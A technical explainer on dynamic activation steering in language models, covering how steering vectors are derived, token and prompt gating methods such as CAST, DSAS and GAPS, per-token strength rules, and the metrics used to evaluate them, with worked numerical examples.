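# Dynamic activation steering: adjusting a language model's internal states while it generates text

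## How activation steering works and what can vary during generation

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its trained weights unchanged. Developers can also change a model's output by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or by putting instructions in its input (prompting). Steering needs no further training, but it does need access to the model's internals. Researchers have used it to make text less toxic, to change its sentiment, to make a chat model refuse more or less often, and to make answers to factual questions more truthful.

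In static steering, the ordinary form, the software adds the same vector at the same strength at every token. In dynamic steering, the vector, its strength, or the tokens where it is added can depend on what happens during generation, usually as measured from the model's internal state.

### One decoding step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each incoming token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), and a stack of layers then works on that vector in order. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, which is why the literature calls the running total the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the two additions that a layer makes to token i as

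h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation, the vector that the layer holds for that token, and MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time.

Earlier tokens influence the current one through the attention term. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's activation. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its key and value do not change as the text grows. The software keeps them in memory (the KV cache) instead of recomputing them. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, feeds it back in as the next input,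 and repeats the process.

A run has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the answer token by token, and each step adds one more set of keys and values to the cache.

When the software edits a token's activation at layer 16, the layers below have already processed that token, so their outputs for it do not change. The layers above compute their keys and values from the edited activation, and these enter the cache, where they affect the processing of later tokens. The edit also shifts the next-token probabilities and may change which token is generated, and that token becomes part of the context. A rule that steers at layer 16 can use the activation there, but not the model's uncertainty about its next token, which is available only after the last layer. A single-pass rule based on that uncertainty therefore has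 to run one step late, as Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Token, Right Time*.

### Making a steering vector

Steering rests on a hypothesis about how models store information: that a high-level property such as politeness or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction gives more of the property. The commonest way to find such a direction is difference in means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety. One runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, records the activation at one chosen layer for each, averages each set, and subtracts:

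v = μ₊ − μ₋

In a model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose two examples of the wanted behaviour give (1.2, 2.0) and (2.0, 1.6), with mean (1.6, 1.8). Two examples of the opposite behaviour give (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with mean (1.0, 1.0). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, v = (0.6, 0.8), which happens to have length one.

A steering vector can also come from a probe, a small classifier that estimates, for example, the probability that an answer is true from the activation h. The estimate is typically sigmoid(θ·h), where θ is a vector of learned weights. θ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between true and false, and the estimate rises fastest in that direction, so θ can itself serve as the steering vector. It can differ from the difference in means, which connects the centres of the two groups of activations, because the probe is trained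 to separate the groups. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Inference-Time Intervention* and kept the difference in means, which performed better and tolerated larger steering strengths.

Eshraghi and colleagues build their steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They rank the features by how much more active they are on text with the target behaviour than on neutral text, then add up the directions of the top ten and scale the sum to length one. They expect this vector to carry less unrelated material than a raw difference in means.

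Whatever its origin, static steering applies the vector by the same update:

h' = h + αv

Here α is the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. With α = 2, the software adds (1.2, 1.6) to every activation. The inner product h·v measures how far a token's activation already lies along the direction. In the toy model, it is 2.32 and 2.48 for the two examples of the wanted behaviour, and 1.5 and 1.3 for the two opposite examples.

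| Token | h | Reading before | h' | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | (2.2, 2.1) | 3.0 |
| B | (2.0, 2.5) | 3.2 | (3.2, 4.1) | 5.2 |

Steering moves token A from off target to on target. Token B was already on target, and steering leaves it with a reading more than twice that of any example used to derive the vector.

### The fixed vectors of 2023

Researchers edited activations during generation before they used fixed steering vectors. The Plug and Play Language Model, published in 2019, used a classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote, which required repeated forward and backward passes. Three methods published in 2023 reduced the run-time work to adding a vector to the activations, and dynamic methods build on them.

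Inference-Time Intervention, a method by Li and colleagues, edits the attention part of each layer, which consists of many parallel units called heads. They trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out data. At every next-token prediction, they shifted the output of each of the 48 best heads along its truthful direction by 15 standard deviations, measured along that direction. This raised scores on a truthfulness benchmark. The shift doesn't depend on the input, so it amounts to one constant vector per layer, which Li and colleagues point out can be written into the model's bias terms with almost no added computation. A dynamic method can't be built in this way, because its edit changes with the current activation.

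Activation Addition needs far less data. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) take a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract the activations of one from those of the other at a chosen layer. They then scale the difference and add it to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first position. They illustrate this with an imaginary model whose activations are single numbers, using the prompt "I love dogs" and a vector from the word "wedding". At layer 6, the activation for "I" goes from 20 to 56, while those for "love" and "dogs" stay at 35 and 5. The method adds nothing to the generated tokens, which pick up the wedding theme through attention. Later work often misses this. Eshraghi and colleagues, for example, wrongly list the method among those that steer every generated token.

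Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, which steers every generated token, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (later papers cite the first author as Rimsky). They use pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter, with one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They take the activation at that letter and average the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair. They then add the resulting vector at one layer, at all positions after the user's prompt. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 agreed enthusiastically if they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and recommended a balanced diet if they subtracted it. Human readers and GPT-4 judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, so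 the researchers kept to a limited range.

### What a uniform push gets wrong

Token B in the table illustrates the usual complaint against static steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises Contrastive Activation Addition in particular because its update ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same multiplier produces different amounts of behaviour in different contexts. Eshraghi and colleagues add that steering a token that is already aligned with the target changes behaviour little, but still moves the activation away from the kind the model was trained on. They argue that these displacements accumulate over the sequence, and that fluency falls as steering strength increases. This mechanism is plausible because the KV cache keeps each needless edit available to every later token.

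Some of the harm from steering can be measured at individual tokens. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, holding a response fixed and measuring how much steering changed the likelihood of each token. Constant steering disturbed many background words. A schedule that used the same direction but put most of its strength on words naming objects or hallucinated content had little effect on the background words. That schedule relied on human annotations that a running system would not have, so it shows what a good rule could gain but is not a usable method. Because the text was fixed, the test measured the disturbance at each token but not how disturbances accumulate when the model chooses its own words.

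The same objection applies to whole inputs. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that steering away from toxicity can make a model worse at tasks that don't involve toxicity. There is also little reason to expect one strength to suit all contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows, and that the α at which it peaks depends on the context. Their proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of vocabulary items, which isn't true of real concepts, but they report the same pattern in tests on eleven language models.

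Researchers who agree that uniform steering is wasteful disagree about which tokens to steer most. Eshraghi and colleagues steer the tokens least aligned with the target. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) does nearly the reverse, steering tokens less when their activations are only weakly aligned with the steering direction, on the grounds that turning them towards it takes a large rotation and does more incidental damage.

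### What can vary, and when the decision falls

Once the choices may differ from token to token, the update for token t becomes

h'ₜ = hₜ + mₜ αₜ vₜ

The factor mₜ, either 0 or 1, determines whether the software steers the token. A gate is the rule that sets mₜ, and its budget is the fraction of generated tokens it may steer. The strength αₜ and the direction vₜ may also change. AlphaSteer, a 2025 method, varies the direction by replacing the fixed vector with a learned transformation of the input. Duration, the last of the four choices, is the pattern of mₜ over time. Zhu and Zhu, for example, begin steering at the final prompt token and stop after a short span, sometimes after that one token.

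In practice, a method can combine these choices. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a gate that takes any value between 0 and 1 and mixes the original and steered activations in that proportion, so it controls both whether to steer and how strongly. Eshraghi and colleagues instead fix the strength, direction and budget, so that any difference between two methods must come from which tokens each one picks.

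Methods also differ in how often they decide whether and how strongly to steer, and in what information they use. Some decide once per prompt. Conditional Activation Steering (Lee et al., 2025) uses the input to decide whether to steer, while another method uses it to predict a steering strength, which it then applies to every token. Such methods can avoid steering on harmless requests, but they cannot adjust when an answer goes wrong halfway through.

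Other methods check each token to determine whether to steer it. One rule in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the token's reading with a probe's decision boundary. If the reading is below the boundary, the rule moves it to a set target value. Otherwise, it leaves the token unchanged. With a boundary of 2, the rule would change token A in the toy model but not token B.

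A rule can also depend on the text generated so far. For example, two answers might both have a reading of 1.0 at the latest token, after readings of 2.5, 2.6 and 2.4 in the first and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 in the second. A gate that uses only the current reading steers both answers equally, although the first is probably a brief dip and the second a steady drift. A gate that uses a running average of recent readings can steer the second more. Even a rule that uses only the current activation depends indirectly on earlier tokens, because attention has already mixed information from them into that activation.

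### How experiments score steering

The direct measure is behavioural shift, the change in an external classifier's score (for toxicity or fear, for example) relative to the same model without steering. The other measures assess the unwanted effects that come with this shift, or combine both.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₜ)

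where pₜ is the probability that the scoring model gave to token t. If every token had probability 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Lower usually means more fluent, and Turner and colleagues use the perplexity of a continuation given its prompt, scored by a separate model, as their measure of disfluency. The figure depends on which model does the scoring, so values from different papers are not comparable. It can also mislead, because a text that repeats one phrase over and over is easy to predict.

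Researchers can guard against that with two measures. Rep-3 is usually defined as the share of three-token sequences that repeat an earlier one, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-token sequences divided by the total. One of the four triples in "the cat sat the cat sat" is a repeat, and three of its five pairs are different, so its rep-3 is 0.25 and its distinct-2 is 0.6. Eshraghi and colleagues report a rep-3 of 0.01 and a distinct-2 of 0.91 for unsteered Gemma 2 2B.

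Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the steered answer to the unsteered one, with a tie counting as half. The judge sees both complete answers to the same instruction in random order. A rate of 50% means no preference. Win rate alone is a poor guide because a gate that hardly changes anything can score well, as one did at the smallest budget in the experiments of Eshraghi and colleagues.

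True*Info is a score used with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions. It multiplies the share of answers judged truthful by the share judged informative, because a model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to every question. If 90% of a model's answers are truthful and 50% are informative, it scores 45%, though the share of answers that are both may differ. Fine-tuned language models normally judge the answers. Li and colleagues checked this automatic judging against human ratings and found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

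## Choosing which tokens to steer

A gate sets the factor m in the update

h' = h + m·αv

A hard gate sets its value m to either 0 or 1, while a soft gate can use any value in between, so m = 0.3 adds three tenths of the full push. The gate's input can be the prompt, the current token's activation or a random number.

### Deciding once, from the prompt

Adding a refusal vector to a chat model makes it refuse almost everything, harmless requests included. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a gate in front of the vector so that it acts only on harmful prompts. Their method, known as CAST, needs a second vector c, the condition vector, which takes no part in the edit and serves only as a detector. They built it from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They averaged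 each prompt's activations over its tokens and took the direction along which these averages varied most. The gate is

m = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, otherwise 0

where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The formula therefore measures how much of the activation lies along c, in either direction. (In practice Lee and colleagues first squash the projection with a tanh function.) A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the inequality. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, harmful prompts had the lower similarities, so the gate opens when the value at layer 7 is below 0.048.

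The software checks this condition once, during prefill, and if it is met, adds the refusal vector at every later step. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which re-ran CAST from its official code, confirms that the check runs only during prefill, to save computation.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Static steering raised these rates to 98.0% and 91.8%, while gated steering raised them to 83.3% and 2.4%. Across all seven models, gated steering led to refusals of between 70% and 91% of harmful prompts and between 1.8% and 6.8% of harmless ones. Harmless refusals are a sensible measure of quality here because the model runs exactly as it would without steering when the gate stays shut.

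The harmless test prompts, however, came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. A detector trained to tell harmful requests from everyday instructions may be unreliable on text that resembles neither. CAST doesn't always fail this way. In a later comparison, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted the condition afresh for toxicity, and CAST left the exam scores of two out of three models intact.

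Prompt gates are also easy to combine. Lee and colleagues made models refuse if the prompt matched either a hate-speech condition or a legal-advice condition. They also reversed one inequality to make a model refuse everything outside a single subject. This worked best when that subject was far in meaning from the others.

This kind of gate suits harmful requests, such as one for a story that glorifies suicide, because the harm is already in the request. But the question "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" produces the same prompt activations whether or not the model goes on to repeat the myth that gum stays in the stomach for years. If the software samples one true answer and one false one, a prompt gate has to treat both alike. The prompt can show that an error is likely, for instance if it touches on a popular misconception, but whether the model makes the error depends on tokens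 it has not yet chosen.

### A factor for every token

A gate that follows the answer has to be computed again at each token. The probe-boundary rule in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* is a hard gate of this kind. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a soft version in Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), with a separate gate at every steered layer. Their method works on top of any existing steering method. If T is the function that turns an activation into its steered version, DSAS mixes the two:

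h' = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

When T simply adds a vector, T(h) = h + αv, this reduces to h' = h + g(h)·αv, so g(h) has the same role as m.

To train the gate for toxicity, the researchers used 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. At each layer, they averaged a sentence's activations into one vector, compressed it to five numbers, and fitted a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the sentence is toxic. They used averages because they had no labels for single tokens, and because a sentence can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. During generation, the software applies the same classifier to each token separately and uses the probability as g. If steering at an early layer has already moved a token's activations away from the toxic region, later layers compute a lower probability and steer it less.

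They tried the gate with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and LinEAS, a steering method that learns a scaling and a shift for each dimension of the activation. For each model, the table gives the toxicity (%) of its continuations of prompts written to provoke toxic text, its perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, and its accuracy (%) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each method, the researchers report the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

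| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 / 13.65 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.81 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.66 / 74.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.28 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.83 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.12 / 74.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 / 14.27 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.52 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.12 / 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 / 14.16 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.78 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.02 / 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.5 / 13.95 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 14.98 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 11.00 / 72.7 |
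| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 / 14.10 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 14.90 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 11.09 / 72.7 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 / 13.95 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 14.78 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 11.04 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 / 14.32 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 15.48 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 11.09 / 73.8 |

Adding the gate lowered toxicity in all nine pairings of model and method. CAST barely reduced toxicity on Gemma because its prompt gate seldom opened, but on the largest model it beat two of the three methods that used DSAS. CAST steers layers 15 to 23, while the other methods in the table edit attention outputs, so the table compares whole methods and not only their gates.

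Both quality measures use non-toxic text, on which a good gate applies almost no steering. They show that DSAS preserves the quality of harmless text, but they barely measure the fluency of the text it does steer. A small demonstration suggests that this fluency can be poor. The researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a stand-in for toxicity. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model drifted into programming with plain CAA but continued the story with CAA and DSAS. Given a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model with both methods avoided bananas but wrote about numbered text files.

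The gate finds roughly the right tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied it, unchanged, to 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic comments, a marked token had a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. This is a fair result for a classifier trained only on labels for whole sentences, but many unmarked tokens still had higher gate values than marked ones.

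They also trained the gate and LinEAS together, with a penalty for changing neutral sentences. This version reached 0.9% toxicity on Gemma, but with the same settings on Qwen 2.5 7B it did not improve on plain LinEAS.

### Gating single dimensions

Once a token gate opens, DSAS and CAST add the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that many of the numbers in an activation carry no information about the unwanted concept, and that others may already have an acceptable value. GAPS therefore multiplies the steering vector, dimension by dimension, by two further gates:

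h' = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here g is the token gate from CAST or DSAS, each m is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

The separability test, m_sep, runs once, before deployment. For each dimension d it estimates the probability A_d that a random example of the unwanted concept has a higher value than a random example of the wanted one. A dimension that carries no information gives one half. The test keeps the dimension if

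|A_d − ½| > 7σ₀, with σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples and σ₀ is the spread that chance alone would produce. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is about 0.015, so a dimension passes if A_d is below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The posterior test, m_post, runs at every token and checks whether the dimension currently expresses the unwanted concept. It models the dimension's values under each concept as a bell curve and steers only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted one. Suppose the values centre on 2 for toxic text and on 0 for harmless text, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 1.6 has a 77% probability of coming from the toxic curve, so the software steers that dimension. A value of 0.3 has a 20% probability, so it doesn't. The calculation assumes that both concepts are equally common, which overstates the probability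 of toxic text in ordinary use. It also treats each dimension separately, although a combination of dimensions may express the concept.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They generated ten continuations for each of 500 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and set the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the table above (they scored MMLU by the probability of the correct option). Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma's continuations were toxic. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52%, DSAS with the separability test to 2.06%, and DSAS with the posterior test to 1.26%. Using both tests reduced it to 0.48%, while perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54. On Qwen, DSAS alone reduced the rate from 6.42% to 4.06%, and using both tests reduced it to 2.32%, but the posterior test alone did better, at 1.86%.

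The second task was to stop the models from mentioning one of seven concepts, such as football or babies. The gains were smaller on this task. On Gemma, mentions fell to 68% of their unsteered level with DSAS and to 53% with GAPS added. On Qwen, they fell to 66% and 59%.

The 0.48% comes from the only setting the researchers used to tune the separability threshold. This probably matters little, because the other thresholds they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. The token gate is a larger source of uncertainty. The researchers describe CAST as checking the current activation at each step, whereas Lee and colleagues' version checks only the prompt, so the CAST results the researchers report may be for a different gate. They also report results for the dimension tests only in combination with a token gate. Most dimensions should fail the posterior test on a harmless token anyway, so it is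 unclear how much the token gate adds.

### One sentence under each gate

Suppose a user asks "What did you think of the essay?" and the model is about to answer "The essay is fine but its author is an idiot". The example below uses invented values, keeps the text fixed, and counts each word as one token. The probe gives the probability that the current activation is toxic. DSAS uses that probability directly as its factor, and the hard gate fires when it exceeds 0.5. For GAPS, the activation has only four dimensions.

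| Token | Prompt gate (CAST) | Hard token gate | DSAS factor | Dimensions steered by GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| essay | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| fine | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| its | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 of 4 |
| author | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 of 4 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 2 of 4 |
| an | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 of 4 |
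| idiot | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 of 4 |

The prompt gate never fires because the question is harmless. If the user had asked for an insult, it would have fired on all ten tokens, including the polite ones. The hard gate steers two of the ten tokens, a budget of 20%. DSAS steers every token a little, and its factors add up to about 2.5 times the full steering strength for one token. GAPS uses the DSAS factor at each token but applies it only to the dimensions that pass.

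When to steer matters as much as how many tokens to steer. The model predicts each token from the activation at the token before it, so in the phrase "an idiot", the last chance to prevent "idiot" is at "an". Steering at "idiot" can only change what follows. A gate that recognises toxic words only after they are generated is therefore one token late. A useful gate has to respond to activations that lead towards such words.

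### Random gates as a control

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group behind *Right Token, Right Time*, gives reason to doubt that careful selection is needed. It decides at random when to steer. Its token gate sets m = 1 with probability p, independently at each token. In the sentence above, with p = 0.5, it might steer "The", "fine", "but", "author" and "idiot". Its block gate flips one coin per sequence to decide whether to steer every token in a leading window of 32 or 64 tokens, or none at all.

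They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One task was to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, and the other was to make continuations of neutral text express fear or sadness. The baselines were no steering, steering at every token, and a carefully written instruction in the prompt. They set the strength for steering at every token and kept it the same when they steered fewer tokens.

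On Llama, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering emotions required more tokens, with over 75% of the effect remaining at p = 0.7. The random token gate outperformed the written instruction in five of the six combinations of model and task. For Gemma, the table gives the fall in the classifier's toxicity score and the rise in its fear score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

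| Random gate | Tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, p = 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Token, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Token, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Token, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| Block of 32, p = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Block of 64, p = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering one token in ten achieves nearly half of the toxicity reduction available at p = 0.9, but only a twentieth of the rise in fear. At this strength, occasional steering may be enough to suppress something, while adding an emotion to neutral text seems to need sustained steering. The block gate appears weaker at equal values of p, but it also steers fewer tokens. At similar shares of steered tokens, neither gate is consistently better, and many of the differences are within the reported spread. A practical drawback of the block gate is that it leaves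 half of the answers unsteered at p = 0.5.

Eshraghi and colleagues found that perplexity and repetition rose steadily on Gemma as the gate steered more tokens. All these runs used added safeguards, including one that restores the activation's original length after each edit. In a separate test, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30, so they probably improved fluency more than skipping tokens did. Steering fewer tokens does not guarantee good text. One continuation with half its tokens steered scored 0.98 for fear but rambled ungrammatically about a COVID infection.

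If a gate that uses no information about the tokens keeps most of the effect while steering half of them, the same result from a selective gate is not evidence that it picks the right tokens. The selective gate has to outperform a random gate that steers the same number of tokens, so Eshraghi and colleagues propose random selection as the control. Published tests of DSAS and GAPS compare them with static steering and other conditional methods, but not with random selection.

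Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added so much noise to DSAS's training data that its classifier learned nothing. The classifier's output settled near 0.5 for every token, and the trade-off between toxicity and quality fell back to that of static steering. So the advantage of DSAS depends on the classifier's information. But most of that advantage could come from telling toxic passages from Wikipedia text, which doesn't require choosing the right tokens within an answer. Testing that ability requires a comparison at equal budgets, such as the one Eshraghi and colleagues later made between the random gate and gates driven by the model's uncertainty about its next token.

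## Setting the strength at each token

Once a gate opens, the software still needs a strength α. Developers usually try several values on test prompts and then use the best one for every token. Theory suggests that a single value will be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. Several methods therefore recompute α, or the whole displacement, at each token.

### How behaviour and text quality change with strength

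Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which one matrix turns the context's activation directly into scores for the next token. They assume that this model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Under those assumptions, steering changes the probability p(z) of a token z to a value proportional to

p(z)·exp(α·M(z))

where M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. Suppose the target concept is joy and only three tokens are possible. "Joyful" has M = 2, "glad" has M = 1 and "grim" has M = −1.

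| α | joyful | glad | grim | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 32.9% | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 16.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

As α increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the steered distribution. That average also rises with α, so "glad" gains probability at first and then loses it to "joyful". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. So there is a useful range of α in which tokens outside the concept are already losing probability but no single token dominates.

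The total probability of a concept C follows an S-shaped curve:

P(C) = ½·(1 + tanh(L/2))

L is the log odds of C after steering. For the target concept, P(C) rises steadily with α. For a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of M, P(C) falls to zero when α is large, whether positive or negative.

Text quality follows a different curve. The measure here is cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, so a higher value means worse prediction. For small α, steering raises it by about

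½·α²·Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and a push in either direction makes it worse. In the example, Var(M) is 1.56 at the start, so α = 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.008 and α = 0.2 by about 0.03.

For very large α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result about real transformers. When the software steers every position, the scores for the next token approach

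LN(v)·Wᵀ

where LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The later layers also normalise their inputs, so what they add stays bounded while αv keeps growing. In the end only the direction of v matters, and the model predicts the same next token whatever the prompt.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They used a judge model to check for the concept in 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, except where a dash or a full stop became the most likely token and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. At α = 200, the most likely tokens under a vector for "evil" included "horrifying" and "murderous".

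These results support lowering α once the concept is already likely, because at the top of the S-curve more steering adds damage but has almost no further effect. But doubling α quadruples the damage, so if all tokens needed steering equally, a weak push on each would do less damage than a strong push on half of them. The case for varying α therefore depends on some tokens needing more steering than others. The theory covers only one prediction at a time, not how edits build up over an answer.

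### Scaling by a probe's score

A simple rule lets a probe set the strength:

αₜ = α·(1 − p(hₜ))

where p(hₜ) is the probe's estimate that the current activation already has the wanted property. If α = 2, a token that the probe rates 90% likely to be truthful gets a push of 0.2, and one rated 10% likely gets 1.8. Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), a 2024 method for making answers more truthful, belongs to this family. It uses several truthfulness vectors instead of one, because false answers differ in kind. The soft gate in DSAS works the same way with the sign reversed, since its probe estimates how likely the unwanted property is.

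At run time this rule uses only the current activation and the probe's weights, so it can act within the same forward pass. But a probability is a poor measure of how far an activation is from the probe's boundary. A probe may give 1% to an activation slightly beyond the boundary and 0.01% to one far beyond it, and the rule then steers both at almost full strength. An overconfident probe gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the rule either steers at almost full strength or barely steers at all.

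### Comparing predictions with and without steering

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) use the model's predictions instead of a probe to set the strength. They wanted to steer two properties at once, such as language and formality, and found that each needed a different strength. They compute a separate steering vector for each position in the answer by contrasting prompts containing four examples of the property with prompts containing four examples of its opposite. They then add this vector to the outputs of the attention heads.

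To set the strength for the next token, the software runs the model twice on the same text, once without steering and once with α = 2. From each of the two distributions it keeps the nucleus, the likeliest tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. It then takes the union of the two sets and rescales both distributions so that each sums to one over that union. If p̃ is the rescaled unsteered distribution and q̃ the steered one, the strength is

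αₜ = min(Σ p̃·ln(p̃/q̃), 2)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

In this example, a model should answer in Italian when asked an English question about two types of desert. The invented probabilities below cover three steps with three candidate tokens each, and the nucleus threshold is 0.5.

| Answer so far | Candidates | Unsteered | Steered at α = 2 | Tokens kept | αₜ |
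|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Two, Due, The | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | Two, Due | 0.915 |
| Due | to, tipi, types | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | to, tipi | 1.477 |
| Due tipi | di, of, e | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | di | 0 |

At the first step the unsteered nucleus contains only "Two" and the steered one only "Due", the Italian word for two. Over these two tokens, the rescaled probabilities are 0.857 and 0.143 without steering and 0.222 and 0.778 with it. The divergence is

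0.857·ln(0.857/0.222) + 0.143·ln(0.143/0.778) = 0.915

At the second step, the model could still treat "Due" as English and continue with "to", so the rule increases the steering strength. By the third step, the Italian words already in the answer make "di" the most likely token with or without steering, so the rule stops steering.

Scalena and colleagues saw the mistake at the second step when they steered only the first token of such an answer, and their model wrote "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering at α = 1 gave a correct Italian sentence, but at α = 4 it gave nonsense made of Italian words. With the dynamic rule, the strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, once the answer contained a few complete words in the right language.

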